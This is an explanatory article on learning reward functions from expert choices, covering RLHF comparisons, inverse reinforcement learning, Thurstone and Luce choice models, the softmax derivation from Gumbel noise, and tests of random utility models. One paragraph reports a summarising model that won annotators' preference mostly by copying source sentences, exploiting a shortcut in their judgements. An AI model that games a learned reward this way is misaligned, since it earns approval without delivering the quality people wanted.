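# Learning reward functions from expert choices: the Luce and Plackett-Luce likelihoods

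## The problem: inferring a reward function from what an expert picks

Learning a reward function from expert choices is a problem in statistics, economics and machine learning. An expert, someone who knows a task well, chooses one of several options. An observer sees the situation, the options and the choice, but not how good the expert thought each option was. From many such records, the observer tries to reconstruct a *reward function*, a rule that gives each option, in its context, a number for how good it is by the expert's standard. Economists usually call this number utility. The *context* is what the expert knows about the situation before choosing, and the *choice set* is the set of options available on that occasion.

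The more familiar problem is to find actions that earn a known reward. In chess, for example, the reward is known in advance to be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains that researchers call inferring rewards from an expert's choices "inverse" because the records contain situations and actions but not rewards.

### Where the picks come from

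One source of picks is an annotator who compares answers written by a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people a text with four candidate continuations or summaries and asked which was best. The text is the context, the four candidates are the choice set, and the chosen candidate is the pick. They collected about 5,000 picks for each of two tasks on writing style and 60,000 for summarising. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

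Drivers and physicians leave similar records of their choices. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) uses de-identified trips made with navigation switched on. At each junction the driver takes one of the available roads, trading travel time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the project used 110 million trips and a reward model with 360 million parameters. Kang gives the example of health economists who study treatment decisions to quantify the unwritten trade-offs physicians make between risk and benefit.

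Game records are a third, unusually clean source. Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007) uses 652 games between strong players on an online server, containing 131,939 moves. It treats each choice as a contest that the chosen move won against all the other legal moves, and a Go position typically has well over two hundred legal moves. On games not used for fitting, the model ranked the player's actual move first 34.9% of the time.

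The rules of Go define the choice set exactly, as does an annotator's screen, but a hospital record shows only the treatment the physician ordered, not the ones the physician considered and rejected. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, list the need for a complete set of options as one limitation of fitting rewards to demonstrations. The options become harder to specify as researchers count more kinds of behavior as choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even pushing a robot away or switching it off as a choice that carries information about the reward, so the analyst must decide what else the person could have done.

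### Why recover the reward and not just copy the behaviour

Training a model to predict the expert's action from the context is simpler than inferring a reward function. With this method, known as imitation learning or behavioural cloning, we do not need to assume that the expert is pursuing a goal. It may be enough if the model will only be used in the conditions under which the expert worked.

The main argument for learning a reward function rather than a policy is that the reward can remain useful when conditions change. A *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, reflects both what the expert wanted and how the surroundings responded. A reward function is supposed to capture only what the expert wanted. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that small changes in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can spoil a copied policy while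 leaving the reward usable. Rawat and Rust describe a demonstration with a simulated four-legged robot. When experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy learned by imitation failed completely, but a reward learned by a method designed for transfer let the robot train again and find a crawling gait.

Their economic example is similar. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past behaviour offers almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

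Route planning gives a practical reason to learn a reward instead of copying the expert's policy. A copied policy must specify what to do at every junction for every possible destination, so in the simplest representation its size grows with the square of the number of road segments. The reward of a road segment stays the same wherever the driver is heading, so Google's engineers could score each segment once, store the results and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route. Worldwide, the share of driving trips for which the system reproduced the traveller's exact route rose from about 43% with a hand-designed formula of travel time plus penalties to about 50% with the learned reward. This comparison shows an advantage over hand-designed rewards but doesn't measure the advantage over copying, which the engineers had set aside largely because of the computing resources it would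 need.

The other alternative is to write the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving. A competent driver balances many considerations but would struggle to say how much weight each should get.

A reward also makes it possible to improve on the examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators can therefore give useful evidence about answers that are better than any they could write, and a model trained to score well on the fitted reward can aim for those answers. In Coulom's work the gain came through search. A program that always played the move with the highest fitted probability was "terribly weak" and made huge blunders.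 When the same fitted strengths guided a stronger program's simulations and search, its win rate against the program GNU Go on the 9×9 board rose from 38.2% to 90.6%.

The inferred reward function, though, captures the standard expressed in the picks, including any shortcuts the experts took. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarising model whose output annotators preferred even to summaries written by people, although the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some annotators used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The annotators did not prefer the model to a baseline that reproduced the first three sentences of the article.

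### A short history

The mathematics is older than any of these uses. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone modelled how people judge which of two stimuli is greater, assuming that the impression each one makes varies from occasion to occasion. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons, which underlies the Elo ratings of chess players, in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a rule for choice among any number of options from a single axiom. Daniel McFadden made such models practical for econometrics in the 1970s, used them to forecast demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened, and won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2000. John Rust extended the approach in 1987 to people who plan ahead. Engineers approached the problem through control theory, where Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of it in 1964, and Andrew Ng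 and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The economists and the computer scientists worked largely separately but, as Rawat and Rust show, arrived at closely similar formulas. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained deep neural networks on human comparisons in 2017, and Ziegler's group applied the method to language models two years later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described its use in building InstructGPT, a forerunner of current chat assistants.

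### Notation and a running example

Suppose an expert chooses among three options, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. For example, the options could be answers to a medical question, where A is correct and clear, B is correct but muddled, and C is wrong. The observer does not know these rewards and has to infer them from the expert's picks.

We write x for the context, S for the choice set, a for an option in S, and r(x, a) for the reward of option a in context x. In the example, S = {A, B, C}, and because the context stays fixed, we can shorten r(x, A) = 2 to r(A) = 2. The rewards of all the options in one choice set, here (2, 1, 0), form the *reward vector*. We call this vector F when its entries are random from the observer's point of view, and F(a) is its entry for option a. A data set consists of N records. The n-th record, (xₙ, Sₙ, aₙ), contains a context, a choice set and the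 option that the expert picked. The parameters θ are the adjustable numbers in a reward model, such as the weights of a neural network or, in the example, the three rewards themselves. P(a | x, S, θ) is the probability that the expert picks a from S in context x if the reward model with parameters θ is right.

### Likelihood, and what two conflicting picks do to a deterministic model

The *likelihood* of a candidate reward function is the probability that it gives to the picks the expert actually made. To compute it one needs a rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities. If each pick is independent of the others once the contexts and choice sets are given, the probabilities multiply:

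L(θ) = ∏ₙ P(aₙ | xₙ, Sₙ, θ)

Suppose the expert chooses among the three answers three times and picks A, A and B. The table shows the probabilities for three candidate reward vectors under the Luce model, which is derived in a later section.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Likelihood of the picks A, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.108 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.037 |
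| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.002 |

The entry in the top row, 0.108, is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.24. The three picks are nearly three times as probable under the rewards 2, 1, 0 as under equal rewards, and more than fifty times as probable as under the reversed ones. *Maximum likelihood* extends this comparison to every reward function the model can express and keeps the one that makes the recorded picks most probable. The 0.108 is the probability of the picks if the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, not the probability that the rewards have those values.

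In practice one maximises the logarithm of the likelihood, partly for numerical reasons. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and has its peak in the same place. Coulom's model gave the moves in its 115,832-move test set an average probability of about 1 in 14.7, and the product of that many such factors has roughly 135,000 zeros after the decimal point.

The most obvious way to turn rewards into probabilities is to assume that the expert always picks the option with the highest reward, so that option gets probability 1 and every other option gets 0. For the picks A, A and B, the likelihood is then 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 if A has the highest reward, 0 × 0 × 1 = 0 if B does, and 0 × 0 × 0 = 0 if C does. Every reward function with a single best option has likelihood zero, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish between them. More data cannot fix this. A record of 999 picks of A and one of B still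 has likelihood zero, although anyone looking at it would say that the expert prefers A.

Allowing ties would account for inconsistent picks, because an expert who rates A and B exactly equal could pick either. But then, after a single stray pick in a thousand, we would have to conclude that the expert is indifferent between them. A reward function that rates all options equal would also fit any record of choices.

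Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy, and it arises immediately in real data. Ziegler and colleagues shared an understanding of their rating task and tried to be consistent, but on questions with four options they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Zeng and colleagues point out that even a single decision maker may act differently in the same situation. Some early methods of inverse reinforcement learning required the expert's behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the analyst's description of the options always leaves out something the expert cared about.

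The deterministic rule also wastes information even when the data contain no conflict. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same predictions as rewards of 200, 1 and 0, because only the order matters. Under a probabilistic rule, an occasional pick of B is evidence of how close B's reward is to A's.

We can still assume that the expert picks the best option if we treat the rewards as random from the observer's perspective. The probability that the expert picks an option is then the probability that this option has the highest reward. In *LITE*, Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) call this the probability of maximality.

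## Why a choice probability is the probability of being the best option

The link between choosing and being best rests on one assumption about the expert. On each occasion the expert sees the realised reward of every option, the number that applies on that occasion, and takes the option with the highest one. The random vector F describes how likely each combination of these numbers is, and the probability of maximality of option a in choice set S is

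p(a, S) = P(F(a) ≥ F(b) for every b in S)

Suppose the realised rewards of A, B and C are 1.4, 1.9 and −0.3. The expert picks B because its reward is the highest. In general, the expert picks B exactly when B's reward exceeds both of the others. The events "the expert picks B" and "B has the highest reward" therefore contain the same reward vectors, so they have the same probability. The same argument works for any number of options and any distribution of F, even if the rewards are dependent.

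Treating a choice probability as the probability of being the best option requires that options never tie for the top. Suppose an expert gives each of two answers a whole number of stars from one to five, independently and with all five scores equally likely. Each answer scores at least as high as the other with probability 0.6. These probabilities add to 1.2, so they cannot both be choice probabilities, and we would need a rule for breaking ties. Menet and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the best option is unique with probability 1. Gaussian rewards satisfy this assumption as long as no two entries have the same mean and perfect correlation.

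They write that when experts maximise reward, the "data likelihood" of their picking an option is "precisely equal" to that option's probability of maximality. This is correct for a single pick, provided F is the distribution of the values the expert acts on. A physician who misjudges a treatment still maximises perceived benefit, so F must be the distribution of the physician's judgements, not of the patients' actual outcomes. The equality holds for a data set with many picks only under a further condition, which depends on why the rewards are random.

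### Thurstone's model

A natural choice for the distribution of F is the Gaussian, which Thurstone used in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting by having people compare specimens two at a time. The impressions that specimens make vary, and the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The observer therefore picks the larger entry of a random vector whose entries are the two impressions.

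Let the impressions of A and B have means μ_A and μ_B, standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and correlation ρ. If they are jointly Gaussian, their difference is Gaussian too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The observer prefers A when the difference is positive, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B))

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With mean rewards of 2 and 1, standard deviations of 1 and no correlation, this gives Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. Thurstone used the formula in the other direction. If an observer prefers A in 76% of comparisons, and we assume equal spreads of 1 and no correlation, then A lies one unit above B on the scale.

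The probability depends on the spreads and the correlation as well as the means. If A's standard deviation rises to 3, the probability falls to 0.62, even though A's average lead is unchanged. With both standard deviations at 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the probability to 0.84. One reason to expect a positive correlation, given by Thurstone, is that an observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. A contrast effect, where one fine specimen makes the other look worse, lowers the correlation.

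Thurstone's general law of 1927 gives each specimen its own spread. He listed five cases of the law with different simplifying assumptions, and the simplest assumes equal spreads and no correlation. Menet and colleagues say that their method, "in contrast to Bradley-Terry and Thurstone", extends naturally to rewards with unequal spreads, which is a fair contrast with the simplest case but not with the general law. With more than two options, Gumbel noise gives the simple Luce formula for the probability of maximality, while Gaussian noise gives no equally simple formula.

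### Three reasons for the rewards to be random

One reason is *fresh noise* in the expert, whose rewards vary from one choice to the next, as Thurstone's impressions do. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* builds on an economic version of this idea, a theory by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in which each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for every decision.

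The randomness can also come from *variation across experts*. Each expert may have stable rewards that differ from other experts', and F is then the reward vector of an expert drawn at random. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, notes that a random utility model can represent either source. Thurstone was more cautious about moving from one person to many. For a single observer, he defined the scale so that the impressions are Gaussian. For a group in which each judge sees each pair once, he had to assume that impressions follow a Gaussian distribution across people. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices. Experts who disagree systematically would violate this assumption.

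Finally, the rewards may be the same at every choice, and the modeller treats them as random only because they are unknown. The distribution of F then describes the modeller's beliefs about the rewards. Menet and colleagues introduce F in this sense, as an unknown reward vector whose distribution the modeller updates as data arrive.

If A is best with probability 0.7, the probability that the expert picks A on one occasion is 0.7 in all three cases.

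### Ten picks of A in a row

Suppose the choice set stays the same and the data contain ten picks of A. If the noise is drawn afresh for each pick, the picks are independent and the probability of the data is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If one fixed but unknown reward vector determines all ten picks, A is either best every time or never, so the probability of the data is the probability that A is best, 0.7. If rewards vary across experts, the probability is about 0.03 for ten experts drawn independently who pick once each, and 0.7 for one expert drawn at random who picks ten times. An analyst therefore needs to know which picks came from the same person.

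The likelihood of a data set is the joint probability that a₁ was best in S₁ on the first occasion, a₂ was best in S₂ on the second, and so on. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives this joint probability when the reward vectors on the different occasions are independent draws. Without independence, the separate probabilities only set limits on the joint one. For example, if two picks each have probability 0.7, their joint probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and it is 0.49 if they are independent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) uses such limits, called Fréchet bounds, to relate choice probabilities to the joint distribution of a person's choices from different sets.

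Multiplying the choice probabilities exaggerates the evidence if a single fixed reward vector lies behind all the picks. Suppose A is the best option with probability 0.7 under one model and 0.5 under another. After ten picks of A, the product is about 29 times as large (1.4¹⁰) under the first model. The correct factor is only 1.4, because the nine later picks were certain once the first had occurred.

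A fixed reward without noise has the same defect as the deterministic rule: it gives probability zero to any data in which the expert chooses inconsistently from the same set. The usual repair is to combine a shared unknown reward with fresh noise:

Fₙ(a) = r(xₙ, a) + εₙ(a)

Here r is the same on all occasions, while the noise εₙ is new each time. Once r is given, the picks are independent and their probabilities multiply. Since r is unknown, we then average the product over the possible reward functions, weighted by their prior probability p(r):

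P(data) = ∫ p(r) ∏ₙ P(aₙ | xₙ, Sₙ, r) dr

The factors have to be multiplied before averaging, because averaging each one first would amount to drawing a new r for every pick.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that the expert's fixed reward favours A and a 25% chance that it favours another option. Because of noise, the expert picks A 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The probability that a single pick is A is again 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

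| Source of randomness | One pick of A | Ten picks of A | Nine picks of A, then another option | Probability of A after ten picks of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise only | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.7 |
| Fixed unknown reward only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed unknown reward and fresh noise | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.029 | 0.9 |

The last column shows what we can learn from the ten picks under each model. If the noise is drawn anew for each pick from a known distribution, we learn nothing from them. In the combined model, the picks make it almost certain that the expert's reward favours A, but the next pick may still not be A.

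*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) places one prior distribution on the shared reward function and combines it with different likelihoods, some for a perfectly consistent person and others for people who make errors. The same structure can represent stable differences between people. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives a formula for a single choice that averages the logit probability over randomly distributed tastes. For several choices by one person, the formula must average the product of that person's choice probabilities over those tastes. Preferences may also drift over time, which is a case between a fixed reward and a completely fresh draw. *Stochastic Evolution of Rationality* (Falmagne and Doignon, 1997) discusses such a model, which predicts the successive rankings that the same people give at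 different times.

The product formula for L(θ) is thus correct when θ describes fixed rewards and the randomness in each factor is new at every pick. Menet and colleagues propose using the probability of maximality to train a model that outputs both an expected reward and its uncertainty. They hope that unequal spreads will help to represent *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. But if the training multiplies the probabilities over the records, as in this formula, the fitted spreads describe how much the expert's choices vary, and this variation need not shrink as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

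*Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing among actions with uncertain rewards, also takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. It draws one complete reward vector from the current distribution over rewards and takes the action with the highest reward in that draw. The expert in the choice model knows the true rewards, whereas Thompson sampling acts as if the random draw were true. If it makes a new draw for each action without updating the distribution, its actions are independent, and it takes action A ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰.

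### Random rewards as random rankings

An expert who takes the best option uses only the order of the rewards. Each realised reward vector without ties ranks the options, so a distribution over reward vectors gives a distribution over rankings. Conversely, given any distribution over rankings of three options, we can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to first, second and third place to get a random reward vector that produces the same choices. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) established this equivalence, and economists now often define a random utility model as a probability distribution over rankings.

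Suppose the six possible rankings of A, B and C have the following probabilities.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.45 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 |
| B, A, C | 0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 |

The probability that the expert chooses an option is the total probability of the rankings that place it above every other available option. When all three options are available, the expert picks A with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, B with 0.20 and C with 0.10. If only B and C are available, the expert picks B in the three rankings that place B above C, which have a total probability of 0.65.

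If an expert draws a new ranking from the table for each comparison, their pairwise choices among A, B and C form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse) about 15% of the time. This never happens if the expert uses one fixed ranking for all three comparisons.

### Testing whether any random utility model fits

For a single choice set, a random utility model can match any choice probabilities. If experts pick A 70% of the time, we give the rankings with A on top a total probability of 0.7. The model becomes testable when the same distribution over rankings has to explain choices from several overlapping sets.

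In the example, the expert picks B with probability 0.65 from B and C, and with probability 0.20 from all three options. The difference, 0.45, is the probability of the ranking A, B, C, in which B beats C but loses to A. If the expert instead picked B with probability 0.20 from the pair and 0.30 from all three, that ranking would have a probability of −0.10. No random utility model can produce such data, because in these models adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one.

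Block and Marschak generalised this calculation to any option a and any choice set D:

K(a, D) = Σ over all sets E that contain D of (−1)^|E∖D| p(a, E)

The exponent |E∖D| counts the options that E adds to D. In a random utility model, K(a, D) is the probability that a is the best option in D while every option outside D ranks above a. These *Block-Marschak polynomials* are therefore never negative in such a model. In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if none of them is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities.

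A later proof by Fiorini makes it easier to see why. We can build each ranking from the worst option to the best, starting with an empty set and adding one option at a time. Every ranking is then a path from the empty set to the full set, and K(a, D) is the probability that flows along the step that adds a to complete D. In the example, 0.60 flows from the empty set to {C}, because the rankings that put C last have a total probability of 0.60. As long as no flow is negative, we can split the flow into paths, and the amount on each path is the probability of that ranking. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses Fiorini's proof for its algorithms.

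Falmagne's test requires the choice probabilities from every possible set, which few data sets contain. It has 12 inequalities for three options and more than two million for 18. Stoye gives a short proof of a test by McFadden and Marcel Richter that also works when some sets are missing. In this test, the probabilities of any list of choices can add up to at most the number of those choices that a single ranking can agree with. For example, a ranking can agree with at most two of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. If people make each of the three choices 70% of the time, the sum is 2.1 and no random utility model fits. When the data contain only choices between pairs, these *triangle inequalities* are a complete test for up to five options. Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether arbitrary choice probabilities fit a random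 utility model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Their faster algorithms nevertheless made it possible to test two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on choices among 18 Apple Watches. They gave each language model 8,807 choice sets 2,000 times apiece, shuffling the order of the watches every time. The test rejected the random utility model for both, though DeepSeek's choices came closer to satisfying it. In a pilot data set of human choices with 25 options and 301 choice sets, the same kind of test did not reject the random utility model at conventional levels (p = 0.14 when using all the choice probabilities).

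This does not show that people choose more consistently than language models, because the human data covered far fewer choice sets, and more than 17 million answers from each model let the test detect very small departures. But no fixed distribution of rewards, of any shape, can account for the two language models' choices across all the sets. This result does not depend on assuming Gaussian rewards, Gumbel noise or independence between options.

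## Luce's choice axiom and the softmax formula

A random utility model has five free parameters for three options and more than six quadrillion for 18. Luce's model needs only one parameter per option. It follows from an axiom about choice probabilities that involves neither rewards nor rankings.

### The axiom and the weights

Let T be a smaller choice set inside S, and let p(T, S) be the probability that the expert's pick from S lies in T. Luce's choice axiom requires, for every option a in T,

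p(a, S) = p(a, T) × p(T, S)

In the running example, suppose the expert picks one of the two correct answers, A or B, 91% of the time when all three answers are available, and picks A 73.1% of the time when only A and B are available. Under the axiom, the expert picks A from all three with probability 0.91 × 0.731 = 0.665. This is as if the expert first chose a group of options and then chose within it as though nothing else had been available. Luce also assumed *positivity*, which means that the expert sometimes picks each option in every pair.

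The weights follow in one step. Let U be the set of all the options, and apply the axiom with U as the larger set and S as the smaller one. This gives p(a, U) = p(a, S) × p(S, U). If we write w(a) for p(a, U), then p(S, U) is the sum of the weights of the options in S, and

p(a, S) = w(a) / Σ_{b in S} w(b)

So the expert picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. Positivity ensures that no weight is zero. Conversely, probabilities defined this way from any positive weights satisfy the axiom, because the total weight of T cancels when we multiply the two factors. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula also shows that p(a, S) is the conditional probability that the expert would pick a from the full set of options, given that the pick lies in S.

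For two options a and b in S, p(a, S) / p(b, S) = w(a) / w(b), so the odds between them do not depend on which other options are available. This property, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), is equivalent to Luce's axiom. The table of six rankings in the previous section violates IIA, because the odds of A over B are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3, when only A and B are available, but 0.70 to 0.20, or 3.5, when C is available too. A random utility model therefore need not be a Luce model.

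Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a principle about choices without randomness, which roughly requires that adding an option nobody would pick leaves the choice unchanged. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) relates the two principles by proving that, without positivity, Luce's axiom holds exactly when the expert first narrows the options to those that are best under some fixed preference, then breaks ties among them using Luce weights. The expert who always picks the single best option, whose likelihood fell to zero after one stray pick, is the case without ties, so Luce's axiom allows this expert and only positivity rules them out.

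Testing the axiom requires choices from overlapping sets. If every choice set is a pair, the axiom as stated has no content, because any smaller set leaves nothing to choose between. The weights in the Luce model still constrain the choice probabilities for pairs. If the expert makes each choice independently, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must be as probable as making the three opposite choices. Luce and Patrick Suppes called this the product rule.

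*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends the product rule to any collection of choice sets, which is useful because records of expert choices rarely cover every pair or every subset. Suppose the data contain choices from {A, B, C} and from the pairs {A, D}, {B, D} and {C, D}. If experts pick A over D more often than they pick B over D, but pick B more often than A from {A, B, C}, no Luce weights can fit the data. Without the choices from {A, B, C}, Luce weights can fit any frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 in the three pairs, so such data cannot refute the model.

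### Why the weights are exponentials of rewards

The axiom gives each option a weight but does not connect the weights to rewards. The weight could be any positive increasing function of the reward, and McFadden mentions the Gaussian distribution function Φ as one option. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, weights of Φ(r) give probabilities of 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. If we add 10 to all three rewards, the probabilities become practically equal. This makes little sense for an expert who cares only about the differences between rewards, since the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

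Suppose instead that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their rewards:

p(a, S) / p(b, S) = ψ(r(a) − r(b))

where ψ is some strictly increasing function. With three options available, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. If d₁ is the gap between A and B and d₂ the gap between B and C, then

ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

Only exponential functions satisfy this equation. Suppose a gap of 1 gives odds of 3. A gap of 2 must then give odds of 3 × 3 = 9, and a gap of one half must give √3, because two such gaps make a gap of 1. The same reasoning gives 3ᵈ for every fraction d, and because ψ is increasing, it cannot take any other value in between. Writing the odds for a gap of 1 as exp(β), we get ψ(d) = exp(βd) and therefore

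p(a, S) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_{b in S} exp(β r(b))

This is the *softmax* formula, which economists call the multinomial logit. The number β is the inverse temperature. With β = 1, the weights of A, B and C are e² = 7.389, e = 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The expert picks A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. With β = 2 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and with β = 0 they are all 1/3. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so choices alone do not determine both β and the scale of the rewards.

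The argument needs three options in one choice set. If experts only ever compare two options, ψ only has to satisfy ψ(d)ψ(−d) = 1, and many functions do. For example, Thurstone's model with unit spreads and no correlation gives odds of 3.17 for a gap of 1 and 11.7 for a gap of 2, whereas the exponential rule would require 3.17² = 10.1 for a gap of 2. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that language model annotators typically compare two answers at a time, so IIA does not require the softmax for such data, though it is a natural choice.

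### The same formula from Gumbel noise

We can reach the softmax from the opposite direction, starting with an expert who always picks the option with the highest realised reward. Let F(a) = r(a) + ε(a), where the noise terms ε(a) are independent and each has the Gumbel distribution. The probability that such a term is at most x is

G(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

and its density, the derivative of G, is g(x) = exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x)). The distribution has mean 0.577, variance π²/6 and a longer tail above than below.

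Option a is best if F(a) takes some value t and every other option's reward is below t. We multiply the probabilities of these independent events and add up over all values of t:

P(a is best) = ∫ g(t − r(a)) ∏_{b≠a} G(t − r(b)) dt

where t runs from −∞ to ∞. Substituting the formulas for g and G gives

g(t − r(a)) = exp(r(a)) exp(−t) exp(−exp(r(a)) exp(−t))

G(t − r(b)) = exp(−exp(r(b)) exp(−t))

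Every factor contains an exponential of −exp(−t) times the weight of one option. Multiplying them adds up these weights. If W = Σ_b exp(r(b)) is the total over all the options, including a, then

P(a is best) = ∫ exp(r(a)) exp(−t) exp(−W exp(−t)) dt

Now let u = exp(−t). Then du = −exp(−t) dt, and as t goes from −∞ to ∞, u goes from ∞ down to 0. Reversing the limits cancels the minus sign:

P(a is best) = exp(r(a)) ∫₀^∞ exp(−Wu) du = exp(r(a)) / W

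This is the softmax with β = 1. To get any other β, we divide the noise by β, which makes its standard deviation about 1.28/β. The rewards of an expert with a high inverse temperature therefore vary little from pick to pick.

Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to the psychologists Holman and Marley and proves it with waiting times. If ε is Gumbel noise, exp(−ε) has an exponential distribution, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Option a's waiting time is exp(−F(a)), so the option with the highest F(a) arrives first. The weight exp(r(a)) is option a's arrival rate. An option's probability of arriving first is proportional to its rate, which is 7.389 for A, 2.718 for B and 1 for C.

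### Yellott's uniqueness theorem

Some noise distributions other than the Gumbel give the same choice probabilities when the expert compares two options. In that case only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and the difference between two independent Gumbel terms has the logistic distribution, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that the Luce model for pairs requires logistic differences. In 1964 R. G. Laha constructed another noise distribution whose differences are logistic, with a formula that fills at least a page. Yellott remarks that "no one would ever be tempted to use" it in a theory of choice, though it is mathematically sound.

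Yellott considered models in which the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. He proved that, for choices from three or more options and all their subsets, such a model is equivalent to Luce's axiom only if the noise is Gumbel. Choices from three options provide more information than pairwise choices because the comparisons share a noise term. The probability of choosing A over both B and C depends on the joint distribution of two noise differences, A's minus B's and A's minus C's. This joint distribution determines the distribution of the noise itself, apart from a constant shift, whereas the distribution of a single difference does not.

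The theorem depends on the rewards being independent. A generous mood like the one Thurstone described raises every reward equally, so it leaves the choices unchanged even though the rewards are no longer independent or Gumbel. Other noise can also give similar choice probabilities. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the odds of A over B are 3.17 in the pair and 3.25 when C is also available. Detecting such a small violation of IIA would take a great many picks. If one chooses the spread of the Gaussian noise to match the Gumbel model, the two models' probabilities for pairs differ by less than one percentage point at every reward gap.

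Yellott also found a weaker condition than Luce's axiom that leads to Gumbel noise. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and we replace each drink by k identical copies. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise of a common shape, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k and every set of rewards. The best of k copies of coffee has reward r(coffee) plus the largest of k noise terms, and the largest of k Gumbel terms is again Gumbel, shifted up by ln k. All three drinks get the same shift, so their probabilities stay the same. With Gaussian noise, the largest term varies less as k grows, so for large k the drink with the highest mean reward is chosen almost every time. The argument applies only when every option is copied equally often. Copying just one option causes a problem for the Luce model, which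 a later section explains.

### Does a Luce chooser maximise anything?

Luce's axiom does not require the expert to maximise anything. An expert could choose by spinning a wheel with slices of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% for A, B and C, resizing the slices in proportion when an option is missing. These choices would satisfy the axiom, though the expert never compares rewards. Yellott similarly contrasts the axiom, which constrains probabilities that an observer can measure, with Thurstone's theory, which postulates a hidden process that produces them. The two accounts predict the same probabilities for picks of the best option, so a good fit to such picks is not evidence that the expert maximises a noisy reward.

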